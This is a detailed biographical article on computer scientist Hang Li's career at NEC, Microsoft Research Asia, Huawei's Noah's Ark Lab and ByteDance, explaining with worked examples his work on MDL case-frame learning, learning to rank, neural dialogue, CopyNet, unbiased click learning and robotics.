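# The career of Hang Li (李航), computer scientist

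## Who is Hang Li, and what did he do in Kyoto, Tokyo and at NEC?

Hang Li (李航) is a Chinese computer scientist who has spent most of his career in company research laboratories, first in Japan and then in China. He works on natural language processing (NLP), information retrieval and machine learning. NLP is the study of programs that analyse, translate or produce human language. Information retrieval is the study of finding the documents that answer a query, as a search engine does. Machine learning is the study of programs that improve at a task by fitting a model to examples instead of following hand-written rules. Li is a Fellow of three professional societies and the author of a widely known Chinese textbook on machine learning.

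Tsinghua AIR, the Institute for AI Industry Research at Tsinghua University in Beijing, lists him as its Chief Scientist and Distinguished Visiting Professor. Its profile dates his posts as follows:

- 1990–2001: researcher at the Central Research Laboratory of NEC, the Japanese electronics company
- 2001–2012: senior researcher and research manager at Microsoft Research Asia, where he worked on learning to rank (training a model from examples to put search results in order of relevance)
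- 2012–2017: chief scientist and director of Noah's Ark Lab, Huawei's AI research laboratory
- From 2017: director of the AI Lab and head of research at ByteDance, and leader of three teams in Seed, the department that develops its large AI models
- Now: AIR

### A doctorate from inside a company

Li earned all his degrees in Japan. *Hang Li's homepage* lists a bachelor's degree in 1988 and a master's in 1990, both in electrical and electronics engineering from Kyoto University, and a PhD in computer science from the University of Tokyo in 1998. He received the PhD eight years after joining NEC.

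Li states in his dissertation, *A Probabilistic Approach to Lexical Semantic Knowledge Acquisition and Structural Disambiguation* (1998), that he did the research at NEC's C&C Media Research Laboratories and at NEC's laboratory in the Real World Computing Partnership, a Japanese national research programme. The thesis research was therefore his job at NEC, or a large part of it. He submitted the dissertation in July 1998 to the University of Tokyo's Graduate School of Science for the degree of Doctor of Science in Information Science. He does not say whether he enrolled as a doctoral student or submitted the work as an outside candidate.

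His supervisor was Jun'ichi Tsujii, who had taught him the fundamentals of NLP when Li was an undergraduate at Kyoto. The committee consisted of Toshihisa Takagi and Hiroshi Imai of the University of Tokyo, Yuji Matsumoto of the Nara Institute of Science and Technology, and Kenji Kita of Tokushima University. Matsumoto had also advised Li at Kyoto. Makoto Nagao had supervised Li's master's thesis there, and Li names him as a lasting influence but says his own approach had become quite different. In the doctoral thesis, Li classes Nagao's work on ambiguous sentences as non-probabilistic and proposes only probability models himself.

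That turn to statistics came from his colleagues at NEC. Kenji Yamanishi introduced Li to the minimum description length principle, the foundation of his thesis, and in 1997 wrote a paper with him on sorting documents into categories. Li did most of the research with Naoki Abe, who co-wrote eight of the eleven papers in the thesis's publication list. Li credits two of his main models to their discussions. Atsuyoshi Nakamura co-wrote a 1995 paper with Li and Abe on learning relations between words. Jun-ichi Takeuchi pointed Li to earlier work by Joe Suzuki that led to another of the thesis's methods.

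### Learning which nouns a verb accepts

The thesis starts from a sentence like "I ate ice cream with a spoon". Grammar allows the spoon to be either the tool or something the speaker ate along with the ice cream. People never notice the second reading because they know that spoons are not food. Giving a program all such knowledge of the world seemed hopeless to Li, so he settled for the narrower knowledge of which nouns can fill which positions around a verb. Linguists call a verb and its positions a case frame, and each position (subject, object, the noun after "with") a slot. A program that has learned that "spoon" often fills the "with" slot of "eat", but rarely that of "ice cream", can choose the right reading without any information about what spoons are.

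The obvious way to learn this is to count, but there is too little data. Li and Abe illustrate the problem in *Generalizing Case Frames Using a Thesaurus and the MDL Principle*, first presented at a conference in 1995 and published in full in the journal *Computational Linguistics* in 1998. In their toy example, a program has seen ten subjects of the verb "fly": "bird" four times, and "bee", "crow" and "eagle" twice each. Simple counting gives "bird" a probability of 0.4 and "swallow" a probability of zero, only because "swallow" was not among the ten. Most of the tens of thousands of nouns in the language would also get a zero.

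Their remedy is to count classes of nouns, which they take from a tree-shaped thesaurus. In the example, ANIMAL is at the top and divides into BIRD (swallow, crow, eagle, bird) and INSECT (bug, bee, insect). A "cut" through the tree is a set of nodes that covers every noun exactly once. This tree has five cuts, from the single class ANIMAL down to the seven separate nouns. The nouns in a class share its probability equally. If BIRD has probability 0.8, each of its four nouns gets 0.2, including "swallow", which did not appear in the data.

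Which cut is right? A high one is simple but fits the observations badly. A low one fits them well but needs many numbers, each resting on very few observations. The minimum description length (MDL) principle, which the information theorist Jorma Rissanen proposed in 1978, settles the matter by treating learning as data compression: the best model is the one that takes the fewest bits to write down, counting both the model and the data encoded with its help. For a cut with $k$ free parameters and a sample $S$ of $|S|$ observed nouns, the quantity to minimise is

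$$L' = \frac{k}{2}\log_2 |S| \;-\; \sum_{n \in S}\log_2 \hat{P}(n)$$

The first term is the cost of the parameters. An estimate from $|S|$ observations has an error of roughly $1/\sqrt{|S|}$, so there is no point in writing it to a greater precision than that, which takes half of $\log_2 |S|$ bits. The second term is the cost of the data, since an efficient code spends few bits on probable nouns and many on improbable ones. (Stating which cut one has chosen also costs something, but Li and Abe make that cost the same for every cut, so it drops out.)

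For the cut [BIRD, INSECT], eight of the ten observations are birds. Each has probability 0.2 and costs 2.32 bits. The two bees each have probability 0.2 divided by three and cost 3.91 bits. That makes 26.39 bits for the data. The cut has one free parameter, because the two class probabilities must add up to one, and half of $\log_2 10$ is 1.66 bits. The five totals come out like this:

| Cut | Free parameters | Bits for the data | Bits for the parameters | Total bits |
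|---|---|---|---|---|
| ANIMAL alone | 0 | 28.07 | 0 | 28.07 |
| BIRD and INSECT | 1 | 26.39 | 1.66 | **28.05** |
| BIRD as a class, the three insects singly | 3 | 23.22 | 4.98 | 28.20 |
| INSECT as a class, the four birds singly | 4 | 22.39 | 6.64 | 29.03 |
| All seven nouns singly | 6 | 19.22 | 9.97 | 29.19 |

[BIRD, INSECT] has the shortest description, so the program estimates that birds fly with probability 0.8 and insects with 0.2. Its description is only 0.02 bits shorter than that of "animals fly", a near tie that is reasonable given only ten observations. If every count in the example doubles, the data take twice as many bits to encode, while each parameter takes 2.16 bits instead of 1.66. The cut with the shortest description is then the list of seven separate nouns, at 51.4 bits against 54.9 for [BIRD, INSECT]. The method therefore generalises when there is little data and becomes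 more specific as data accumulate, without anyone having to set a threshold by hand.

A real thesaurus has far too many cuts to try one by one, so Li and Abe's algorithm, Find-MDL, works upwards from the leaves. At each class, it either keeps the best cuts already found below or replaces them all with the class itself, whichever gives the shorter description length. Because the total description length is a sum over the branches of the tree, these local choices provably produce the best cut overall. Li ran the algorithm on WordNet, a hand-made English thesaurus from Princeton with about 50,000 noun nodes, and it took about a second per slot on a workstation of the time.

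He used 126,084 sentences from the *Wall Street Journal* and left the extraction errors in, so the recorded objects of "eat" include "sandwich" and "lobster" but also "debt", "sawdust" and "rope". The program gave food the highest probability, 0.39, and living things the second highest, 0.11. Artefacts, the class that contains rope, got 0.08. Li judged such results by eye and found that they agreed with intuition. That is fair for "eat" but harder to accept for the objects of "fly", where the leading class was "entity", which is broad enough to include an airplane, a flag and an executive.

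### The test on ambiguous sentences

A better test of the learned patterns is whether they help a program read sentences correctly. In the standard exercise, the program is given four words, such as "eat", "ice cream", "with" and "spoon", and must decide whether "with spoon" belongs to "eat" or to "ice cream". It compares how probable the noun class of "spoon" is after "eat with" and after "ice cream with", and chooses the reading with the higher probability.

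In their 1995 version, Li and Abe tried this on only 172 cases. Using the MDL patterns, they could decide about half of the cases, and 88.2% of those decisions were correct. They reached 84.9% accuracy on the full set by also generalising over the first noun, passing the undecided cases to an older method and guessing the rest. Always choosing the noun would have scored 70.2%. They called the statistical significance of their improvement over earlier work moderate.

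The thesis has a much more solid test. Li divided a hand-parsed collection of *Wall Street Journal* text into training and test portions ten different ways, with about 820 test cases each time, and ran rival methods on the same material:

| Method | Correct |
|---|---|
| The same answer every time | 56.2% |
| Selectional association (Resnik) | 76.7% |
| Lexical association (Hindle and Rooth) | 80.7% |
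| MDL with WordNet | 82.2% |
| Learned correction rules (Brill and Resnik) | 82.4% |
| MDL with word clusters, then WordNet | 85.2% |

These cases were harder than the 172 of 1995, as the first row shows. Lexical association does surprisingly well for a method that ignores the final noun and is based only on whether "with" tends to follow the verb or the first noun. But in 8.8% of the test cases, the same verb, first noun and preposition occurred with different final nouns and different correct answers, so no method that ignores the final noun can get all of those right.

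MDL with WordNet alone did not beat the correction rules. Adding a second source of word classes raised the result to 85.2%. In *Clustering Words with the MDL Principle* (1996), Li and Abe had described how to build a thesaurus from text by grouping nouns that occur with the same verbs. The procedure merges classes step by step and stops when another merge would lose more information about the data than it saves in parameters. In one run it grouped "stock", "security" and "bond" together, although "stock" was several times as frequent as the other two.

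Classes of this kind fit the newspaper's usage closely but cover less of the vocabulary than WordNet. On the thesis data, they decided 51.3% of the cases and were right in 98.3% of those. WordNet decided 74.3% and was right in 94.5% of those. Li's final method therefore uses these classes first, then WordNet if they give no answer, and a default choice if both fail.

Li describes the 85.2% result as better than the state of the art. It beat the methods he ran himself by nearly three points. The best published figure he cites from elsewhere is 84.5%, by Michael Collins and James Brooks, but they used a different selection of sentences. Li concedes that directly comparing results across data sets means little, so the lead over Collins and Brooks is unproven.

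In the thesis, Li also addressed how a verb's slots depend on one another, a problem he believed nobody had yet tackled by learning from data. "She flies Japan Airlines" and "That airline company flies jets" are both good English, but "That airline company flies Japan Airlines" is odd, so what can be the subject depends on the object. Li represented these dependencies as a network of probabilities between slots and again used MDL to decide which ones the data justified. Ideally he would have combined noun classes and dependencies in a single model, but he reported that there was far too little text available to estimate one accurately. He listed collecting enough data among his open problems.

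Neural language models have since replaced hand-made thesauruses and case frames. They learn such preferences by predicting the next word in huge amounts of text. *Steering Prepositional Phrases in Language Models* (2025) returned to phrases beginning with "with" and examined how Google's Gemma-2 model selects the words that complete them.

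## What did he work on at Microsoft Research Asia and Huawei, and with whom?

Li joined Microsoft Research Asia in Beijing in June 2001. By 2011 he was a manager in its Web Search and Mining Group. His best-known work there is on how search engines rank their results. Tsinghua AIR also credits him with contributions to the search engine Bing, the Office suite and the database system SQL Server, but gives no details.

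### Learning to rank

A search engine collects the documents that contain the query words and sorts them by a score. Researchers traditionally wrote the scoring formula themselves. The best-known formula, BM25, scores a document higher the more often it contains the query words, gives rare words more weight, corrects for length and has only a couple of numbers to tune. Web pages provide many more signals, such as the text of links pointing to a page, its PageRank (a measure of importance based on links) and users' clicks. In *A Short Introduction to Learning to Rank*, Li (2011) says the field turned to machine learning because there were so many of these signals and because search logs provided a huge amount of training data.

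Human judges can also supply training data by grading each pair of query and document on a scale such as perfect, excellent, good, fair and bad. In Li's example, the company's home page is perfect for the query "Microsoft", and the Wikipedia article about the company is excellent. A program then describes each pair by a list of numbers, called features, and learns a function that turns the features into a score.

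The usual measure of the resulting ranking is NDCG (normalised discounted cumulative gain). A document of grade $y$ scores $2^y - 1$ points, divided by $\log_2(1 + \text{position})$, so good documents count for more near the top. NDCG is the sum of these scores divided by the sum for a perfect ordering. In Li's example, seven documents have grades 3, 3, 2, 2, 1, 1 and 1. If the engine swaps the first and the fourth, the top result scores 3 points instead of 7, and NDCG is 0.43 at the first position and 0.69 over the first three.

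Unfortunately, a program can't easily train on NDCG itself. Small changes in the scores leave it unchanged until two documents trade places, and then it jumps. Most methods therefore minimise a smoother substitute, and they fall into three groups according to what that substitute looks at:

- Pointwise methods predict the grade of each document separately. They work hard to get the grade exactly right, although only the order matters, and they ignore which documents belong to the same query.
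- Pairwise methods take two documents for the same query and learn which should come first. Ranking SVM, RankBoost and RankNet work this way.
- Listwise methods treat all the documents for a query as a single training example.

Pairwise methods were the main approach when Li's group took up the problem, and they had two flaws. They penalized a mistake at the bottom of the page as heavily as one at the top. Queries with many documents also dominated the training. In another of Li's examples, a query with seven documents yields 14 pairs and one with ten documents yields 31. *Adapting Ranking SVM to Document Retrieval* (2006), by Yunbo Cao, Jun Xu and colleagues, addressed both flaws by giving the pairs different weights. Xu was then at Nankai University, and Li and Tie-Yan Liu were among the Microsoft co-authors.

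### ListNet, step by step

A year later, Li and Liu tried dropping pairs. In *Learning to Rank*, Zhe Cao, Tao Qin and colleagues (2007) proposed the listwise approach and a method called ListNet. Cao and Qin were at Tsinghua University, Liu and Li at Microsoft, and their co-author Ming-Feng Tsai at National Taiwan University. To measure the difference between two rankings in a way that changes smoothly with the scores, they turned the scores into probabilities.

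Suppose documents A, B and C have scores of 2, 1 and 0, and a ranking is filled at random from the top. Each remaining document's chance of taking the next place is proportional to the exponential of its score. The exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11, so A comes first with probability 7.39/11.11, or 0.665. B then comes second with probability 2.72/3.72, or 0.731. The order A, B, C therefore has probability 0.665 × 0.731, or 0.486, which is higher than that of any other order.

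In principle, one could compare the probabilities of all possible orders under the model with those under the judges' grades. But ten documents already have 3.6 million orders. ListNet uses only the probability that each document comes first, which Cao and colleagues proved one can calculate without listing the orders:

$$P_s(j) = \frac{\exp(s_j)}{\sum_{k}\exp(s_k)}$$

The program calculates these probabilities twice, once from the human grades $y$ and once from the model's scores $z$. Training minimises the cross-entropy between the two sets:

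$$L(y,z) = -\sum_{j} P_y(j)\,\log P_z(j)$$

This is smallest when the two sets agree. If the judges give A, B and C the grades 2, 1 and 0, the target probabilities are 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. Here are three possible models, with natural logarithms:

| Model's scores for A, B, C | Resulting probabilities | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 1, 0 (correct order) | 0.665, 0.245, 0.090 | 0.832 |
| 1, 2, 0 (top two swapped) | 0.245, 0.665, 0.090 | 1.253 |
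| 2, 0, 1 (bottom two swapped) | 0.665, 0.090, 0.245 | 0.987 |

The two faulty models each have one pair in the wrong order, so counting wrong pairs doesn't distinguish them. ListNet's loss is 0.42 above its minimum when the mistake is at the top and 0.15 above it when the mistake is at the bottom.

The correction for each score is the target probability minus the model's probability. In the second row, the correction is +0.42 for A, −0.42 for B and zero for C, so one full step would move A from 1 to 1.42 and B from 2 to 1.58. A second step would put A ahead, at 1.67 against 1.34. The real program can't change the scores individually because they all come from one shared set of feature weights, so it adjusts those weights one query at a time.

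Cao and colleagues compared ListNet with the three pairwise methods on three collections. The first, from the TREC evaluation campaign, had about a million pages from US government websites but only 50 queries. OHSUMED had 348,566 medical documents and 106 queries. The third came from a commercial search engine and had about 25,000 queries, each with a thousand documents. For the first two, they reported mean average precision (MAP), which is high when the relevant documents come early in the list:

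| Method | TREC | OHSUMED |
|---|---|---|
| ListNet | 0.216 | 0.305 |
| RankNet | 0.197 | 0.303 |
| Ranking SVM | 0.193 | 0.297 |
| RankBoost | 0.174 | 0.297 |

ListNet had a clear lead on the government pages, though that test used only 50 queries. On the medical collection, ListNet and RankNet practically tied, and Ranking SVM beat ListNet on NDCG over the first three and the first five results. ListNet also beat RankNet and RankBoost on the commercial data, which were too large for the group's Ranking SVM software.

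During training on the TREC data, RankNet's pairwise loss kept falling after 60 rounds while its NDCG got worse, so reducing the loss was no longer improving the rankings. ListNet's loss and NDCG levelled off together. All the ListNet experiments used a linear scoring function, so the gains did not come from a deep network.

### AdaRank and the contest between approaches

In the same year, *AdaRank* (Xu and Li, 2007) optimized the evaluation measure more directly. Jun Xu had by then moved to Microsoft. The method adapts boosting, which combines many weak predictors into a strong one. Each weak predictor in AdaRank is a single feature, such as the BM25 score. All queries start with equal weight. The program picks the feature that ranks the documents best by the chosen measure, MAP or NDCG, and adds it to the model. It then increases the weight of the queries that the combined model still ranks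 badly and picks again. The jumps in the measure don't matter because the program only has to evaluate it.

Xu and Li found that AdaRank beat BM25, Ranking SVM and RankBoost on all four collections they tested. Its MAP gains were statistically significant on the medical data and two newspaper collections, but only some of its NDCG gains on the newspapers were. Some of the gains on the government pages were also not significant, which Xu and Li attributed to having only 50 queries. They left comparison with other methods that directly optimise the evaluation measure to future work.

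Such comparisons needed common data. *LETOR*, which Liu, Xu, Qin and Li wrote with Wenying Xiong of Peking University, supplied a public benchmark. Liu's (2009) review of the field, *Learning to Rank for Information Retrieval*, found that the LETOR results seemed to favour the listwise approach. That is reasonable evidence, but Liu had helped to invent ListNet and to build the benchmark.

LambdaMART, the method that won out in practice, came from elsewhere in Microsoft. Burges, the first author of RankNet, describes in an overview how LambdaMART developed from RankNet. It uses pairs, but weights each by how much swapping the two documents would change a measure such as NDCG, and it replaces the linear function with a large set of decision trees. Li classed it as pairwise in 2011, so listwise methods did not win outright. In 2019 he co-wrote an extension of LambdaMART for learning from biased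 clicks. Neural language models that process the query and the document now do much of what hand-made features did. Engineers often train these models with the same exponentials and cross-entropy as ListNet, and this part of ListNet has stayed in use longer than its linear model.

Liu was Li's most regular collaborator in this work and worked on the 2006 paper, ListNet and LETOR. Xu was first author of AdaRank and, in 2008, of another paper on optimising ranking measures, written with Liu, Li and Wei-Ying Ma, who later became Li's colleague at ByteDance. The authors did not record how they divided the work, so the order of names is the only guide to who contributed most.

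### Suggesting the next query

Li also worked on what users type after their first query. Tsinghua AIR says he shared the Best Application Paper award at KDD 2008, a leading data-mining conference, but doesn't give the paper's title. It is almost certainly *Context-aware query suggestion by mining click-through and session data* (2008), which Li wrote with Huanhuan Cao, Daxin Jiang, Jian Pei, Qi He, Zhen Liao and Enhong Chen.

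Earlier systems suggested queries without considering the ones just before. But someone who types "gladiator" after "Colosseum" probably wants something different from someone who types it after "Russell Crowe". Most exact sequences of queries are too rare to learn from. Li had met the same problem with nouns at NEC, and the solution is again grouping. The program first clusters queries into concepts, using the pages people clicked on after typing them. It then stores the sequences of concepts from past search sessions in a tree. When a user types a query, the program looks up the recent sequence in the tree and suggests what earlier users searched for next.

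A longer version, *Mining Concept Sequences from Large-Scale Search Logs for Context-Aware Query Suggestion* (Liao, Jiang and colleagues, 2011), tested the method on 4 billion queries and 5.9 billion clicks from a commercial search engine. The method offered suggestions more often than three other methods did, and its suggestions were better. Li kept working with Jiang and Pei after he left Microsoft for Huawei, and the three surveyed the field in *Mining Search and Browse Logs for Web Search* (2013).

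### Noah's Ark Lab and the turn to neural networks

Huawei founded Noah's Ark Lab in Hong Kong in 2012, with the machine-learning researcher Qiang Yang as its first head. Li joined that year and served as chief scientist and director. According to Tsinghua AIR, he contributed to Huawei's smartphones and its app store, AppGallery, during this period.

Zhengdong Lu was his main co-author on conversation and text generation, and Lifeng Shang was first author of their best-known chatbot paper. Li also lists a 2018 paper with Xin Jiang, Shang and Z. Li on using reinforcement learning to train a program to paraphrase. It came out after Li had moved to ByteDance. Jiang did not co-write any of the conversation papers described here.

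The lab's first chatbot worked like a search engine. In 2014 Zongcheng Ji, Lu and Li treated conversation as retrieval, with the program searching a large store of old replies and ranking the candidates for each new message. This applied learning to rank in a new setting. Its obvious weakness was that the program could only repeat what somebody had already written, sometimes including the wrong person's name.

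In *Neural Responding Machine for Short-Text Conversation* (2015), Shang, Lu and Li used a neural network to write the reply instead. One recurrent network, the encoder, reads the message word by word and turns it into lists of numbers. A second, the decoder, uses these to produce the reply one word at a time. In the "global" version, the decoder uses a single summary of the whole message. In the "local" version, it can give different weights to different words at each step, a technique called attention. The "hybrid" version combines the two.

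The training data came from Weibo, a Chinese service similar to Twitter. Shang and colleagues collected hundreds of millions of posts with their replies, then removed advertisements, trivial replies such as "wow" and everything after the first 30 replies to a post. This left about 4.4 million post-reply pairs, from 219,905 posts with about 20 replies each. Training each version took about two weeks on one graphics processor.

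Five experienced Weibo users then judged replies to 110 new posts. They marked a reply as suitable if it clearly fitted, neutral if it was very general or would fit only in a particular situation, and unsuitable otherwise. The rivals were the retrieval system and a translation program that treated each reply as a "translation" of the post:

| System | Suitable | Neutral | Unsuitable |
|---|---|---|---|
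| Neural, hybrid | 39.3% | 37.1% | 23.6% |
| Neural, local | 36.0% | 34.5% | 29.5% |
| Neural, global | 34.0% | 28.9% | 37.1% |
| Retrieval | 29.8% | 38.7% | 31.5% |
| Translation | 5.6% | 20.0% | 74.4% |

Shang and colleagues reported appropriate replies to over 75% of posts. That figure includes neutral replies as well as suitable ones, and the retrieval system reached 68.5% by the same count. The share of clearly suitable replies is a more useful comparison, at 39.3% against 29.8% for retrieval. The hybrid version's lead over retrieval was statistically significant, but the local version's lead fell just short of significance and the global version was no better than retrieval. Agreement among the five judges was only fair.

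The system also answered each message on its own, with no memory of earlier ones. Its replies tended to be general and rarely mentioned a name or a date. Its several replies to a post about a first day as a vegetarian included sensible encouragement, but also an invitation to follow the writer on Weibo for a long and healthy life, apparently because the filter had missed some advertisements.

The Neural Responding Machine was early work on a method that several groups were trying at once. Oriol Vinyals and Quoc Le also published a neural conversation model in 2015, as did Alessandro Sordoni and colleagues. *Neural Matching Models for Question Retrieval and Next Question Prediction in Conversation* (2017) listed the Neural Responding Machine first among such models.

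### CopyNet

The trouble with names arose because the decoder could only choose words from a fixed list of 40,000. A good reply to "my name is Chandralekha" needs a word that is probably not on the list. In *Incorporating Copying Mechanism in Sequence-to-Sequence Learning* (2016), Jiatao Gu and Victor O.K. Li of the University of Hong Kong and Lu and Hang Li of Huawei let the decoder copy words from the message. At each step, their model, CopyNet, gives one score to every word on its list and another to every word in the input. It converts all the scores into a single set of probabilities and adds together the two probabilities of any word that is in both places. After copying a word, the decoder receives information about where that word stood in the input, which helps it go on to the next one and so copy a whole phrase. The model learns from ordinary examples which words to copy, so nobody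 has to label them.

Gu and colleagues tested CopyNet on artificial dialogues built from 173 conversational patterns with slots for details such as names and dates. When the fillers in the test had never occurred in training, CopyNet produced exactly the expected reply in 50.5% of cases, against 13.5% for a network with attention but no copying. When training and test drew on the same fillers, the gap was narrower, at 61.2% against 44.1%. CopyNet also did better at summarising real Chinese news items. On ROUGE-1, which measures the overlap of single words or characters with a human summary, it scored 35.0, against 29.9 for the best earlier model.

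CopyNet's summaries could still be wrong when it copied words accurately. According to one news item, it was too early for magnesium batteries to replace lithium ones. In CopyNet's summary, mass-produced magnesium batteries would replace them, and the human-written headline was hardly more cautious. CopyNet also could not translate, because it copied words exactly as they appeared in the source.

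*Sequential Copying Networks* (2018) extended the idea with a model that picks the start and end of a phrase and copies the whole phrase at once. By then the transformer, an attention-based network introduced in 2017, was starting to replace the recurrent networks that both Huawei systems depended on. Today's chatbots are transformers trained on far more text. They build words from smaller pieces, so they can write an unfamiliar name without a separate copying mechanism, and they keep track of long conversations.

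## What did he lead at ByteDance, and where is he now?

Li joined ByteDance, the Beijing company that owns TikTok, in 2017. Its AI Lab was a year old, and its first head was Wei-Ying Ma, whom Li knew from Microsoft Research Asia. According to TAIBO's *Li Hang, the head of ByteAI Lab, has officially stepped down* (2025), a translated Chinese post, Ma reported directly to ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, and Li took over the lab when Ma left in mid-2020. Ma co-founded AIR with Ya-Qin Zhang that same year, and he and Li both work there now.

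### Correcting clicks for position

Li's search work at ByteDance dealt with the data used for learning to rank. Human judgments of search results are slow and expensive to collect. Clicks are almost free, but people tend to click results near the top of the page even when a better one is further down, which researchers call position bias.

In *Unbiased LambdaMART*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2018) adapted LambdaMART, Microsoft's tree-based ranking method, to correct for position bias. Ziniu Hu, of the University of California, Los Angeles, was an intern at the AI Lab, where Yang Wang, Qu Peng and Li worked.

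Earlier methods gave more weight to clicks far down the page. If a relevant result in fifth place gets only a quarter of the clicks it would get at the top, each click there counts four times. But LambdaMART learns from pairs of results, one clicked and one not, and a missing click is ambiguous too. The user may have rejected the result or never seen it. Hu and colleagues therefore gave each position two ratios, one for clicks and one for missing clicks:

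$$P(\text{click at } i) = t_i^{+}\,P(\text{relevant}) \qquad P(\text{no click at } j) = t_j^{-}\,P(\text{irrelevant})$$

The program sets both ratios to 1 for the first position. When a user clicks the result at position $i$ but not the one at position $j$, the program divides that pair's contribution to the training loss by $t_i^{+} \times t_j^{-}$.

Here is an example with invented numbers. A search engine always shows result A first and result B fifth. The fifth position has a click ratio of 0.25 and a no-click ratio of 0.8. In 40 searches, users click exactly one of the two:

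| What users did | Searches | Weight of each | Corrected total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clicked A, not B | 28 | 1 / (1 × 0.8) = 1.25 | 35 |
| Clicked B, not A | 12 | 1 / (0.25 × 1) = 4 | 48 |

The raw clicks favour A by 28 to 12. After the correction, B leads by 48 to 35, and the program learns to rank B higher.

The program also has to work out the ratios. It starts with all of them at 1 and trains the ranker for one round. It then computes new ratios by comparing the ranker's total loss at each position with its loss at the first, and uses them in the next round. Some earlier methods measured the bias by shuffling live search results, which gives users worse results during the measurement.

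Hu and colleagues' proof that the method removes the bias relies on an approximation. A result's chances of getting a click and of not getting one must add up to 1, so if two results of different relevance can appear at the same position, both equations hold exactly only when both ratios are 1, which means there is no bias. The case for the method therefore depends on the experiments.

For the first experiment they used a Yahoo collection with 29,921 queries and 710,000 documents that human judges had graded. It came without clicks, so they simulated them, using eye-tracking data on how often people look at each position. These are the results for LambdaMART with different training data, measured by NDCG for the top result:

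| Training data | NDCG, top result |
|---|---|
| Raw clicks | 0.658 |
| Clicks corrected by shuffling results | 0.669 |
| Clicks corrected by the best earlier method | 0.685 |
| Clicks corrected by the new method | 0.717 |
| Human grades | 0.745 |

The new method recovered about two thirds of the performance the ranker lost by learning from clicks instead of human grades. However, the simulated users in this test behaved much as the method assumes, with clicks depending only on position and relevance. The method also performed best when the simulated users instead read down the page and stopped once they were satisfied.

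The second experiment ran for 16 days on real users of the search engine in Toutiao, ByteDance's Chinese news app. It compared a ranker trained on raw clicks with one trained on corrected clicks. Each handled about 1.5 million queries a day. Because users' clicking habits varied so much, the team chose a milder correction, which takes the square root of each estimated ratio, so that 0.25 becomes 0.5. With the corrected ranker, the share of searches in which the first click fell on the top result rose by 2.64% in relative terms, and the share in which it fell on one of the top five rose by 0.80%. Both gains were statistically significant.

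Human assessors then compared the two rankers on 100 queries. They preferred the corrected one on 21, preferred the other on 11, and saw no difference on 68. Chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in nine, so the click figures are better evidence.

Li later confirmed that Toutiao's search engine had used the algorithm. *A General Framework for Pairwise Unbiased Learning to Rank* (2022) introduced a variant that outperformed the original when a user's decision to look at one result depends on the others.

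### From the AI Lab to head of research

By January 2023 Li had a new title, Head of Research. In an interview with the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM, 2023), he said he was leading teams in NLP, robotics, AI for science and responsible AI. The interviewer described him as the former director of the AI Lab, but press reports from 2025 still called him the director, so he may have held both posts.

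He gave examples of those teams' work. The robotics team had won a 2022 competition in which a simulated robot must find an object in an unfamiliar building. The science team had worked with Peking University on a deep-learning method for solving Schrödinger's equation, the basic equation of quantum mechanics, for solid materials. The NLP team had built the dialogue system for the Dali Smart Lamp, a desk lamp with cameras and a screen that ByteDance released in 2020. A child could point at a word in a book and ask the lamp what it meant. Tsinghua AIR also credits Li with contributions to ByteDance's office software, Lark, and to Seed's video generation and speech translation.

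His responsibilities then narrowed. ByteDance founded Seed in early 2023, after the success of ChatGPT. TAIBO reports that, starting that year, the lab's language-model group and the team behind its video generator, PixelDance, moved to Seed one after the other. Li kept robotics, AI for science and responsible AI.

### "Trustworthy LLMs"

The best-known product of the responsible AI work is a survey of what companies should test before they release a large language model (LLM). Liu, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Trustworthy LLMs*, started from a practical complaint. OpenAI had spent six months aligning GPT-4, that is, making it behave as people intend, but developers had little guidance on how to check whether such work had succeeded. The survey divides the subject into seven categories and 29 sub-categories, which the MIT AI Risk Repository's *Trustworthy LLMs* (2026) lists as follows:

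| Category | Problems to test for |
|---|---|
| Reliability | misinformation, hallucination (invented facts), inconsistency, miscalibration (misplaced confidence), sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) |
| Safety | violence, unlawful conduct, harms to minors, adult content, mental health issues, privacy violation |
| Fairness | injustice, stereotypes, preference bias, unequal performance across groups |
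| Resistance to misuse | propaganda, cyberattacks, social engineering, leaking copyrighted text |
| Explainability and reasoning | lack of interpretability, weak logical reasoning, weak causal reasoning |
| Social norms | toxicity, unawareness of emotions, cultural insensitivity |
| Robustness | prompt attacks, changes in the data over time, effects of the model's own interventions, poisoned training data |

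Liu and colleagues tested several widely used models on eight of the 29 sub-categories, generating many of the test questions automatically from templates. Models with more alignment training tended to be more trustworthy overall, but the benefit varied by category.

One likely reason is the training data. According to *Generative AI in Cybersecurity* (2024), the survey identified an imbalance in alignment data from the AI company Anthropic, which often covered violence but hardly covered child abuse or self-harm. A model trained on such examples may learn good behaviour unevenly, which is a sound argument against judging a model by a single safety score. The measurements are less useful now because they cover models from 2023 and leave 21 of the survey's own sub-categories untested.

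The first author, Yang Liu, is a different person from the Yang Liu who is now dean of AIR and the researcher of the same name who left AIR in 2025. The other co-authors were Yuanshun Yao, Jean-Francois Ton, Xiaoying Zhang, Ruocheng Guo, Hao Cheng, Yegor Klochkov and Muhammad Faaiz Taufiq. Several of them kept writing with Li, including Liu and Yao, who were among his co-authors on a 2025 article in *Nature Machine Intelligence* about making a trained model forget particular data.

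Li had another regular group of co-authors for his papers on agents, programs in which a language model plans a task and uses tools to carry it out. He lists one agent that searches for academic papers and another that builds a long-term memory from visual and audio input. Y. He and Y. Lin worked on both.

### Robots that follow instructions

Tao Kong's robotics team at ByteDance reported to Li, according to TAIBO's *ByteDance robot research No.1 Kong Tao leaves his job* (2025). By the same account, Kong joined ByteDance after finishing a doctorate at Tsinghua in 2019, when the company did no robotics research, and built the team up from one intern.

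*GR-2* (2024), one of the team's robot models, credits Kong under model training, data collection and writing, and Hongtao Wu under those three and evaluation. It credits Li only under writing, so he probably directed this research more than he carried it out.

Its successor, GR-3, came out in July 2025. Kong, Li and others, including Wu's colleague Chi-Lam Cheang, wrote the *GR-3 Technical Report* (2025), which gives Wu's address for correspondence. GR-3 is a vision-language-action model, which takes in camera images and an instruction in ordinary language and outputs a short sequence of movements. It combines two networks with about four billion parameters in total. The first, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL, interprets the images and the instruction. The second produces the movements by a method called flow matching.

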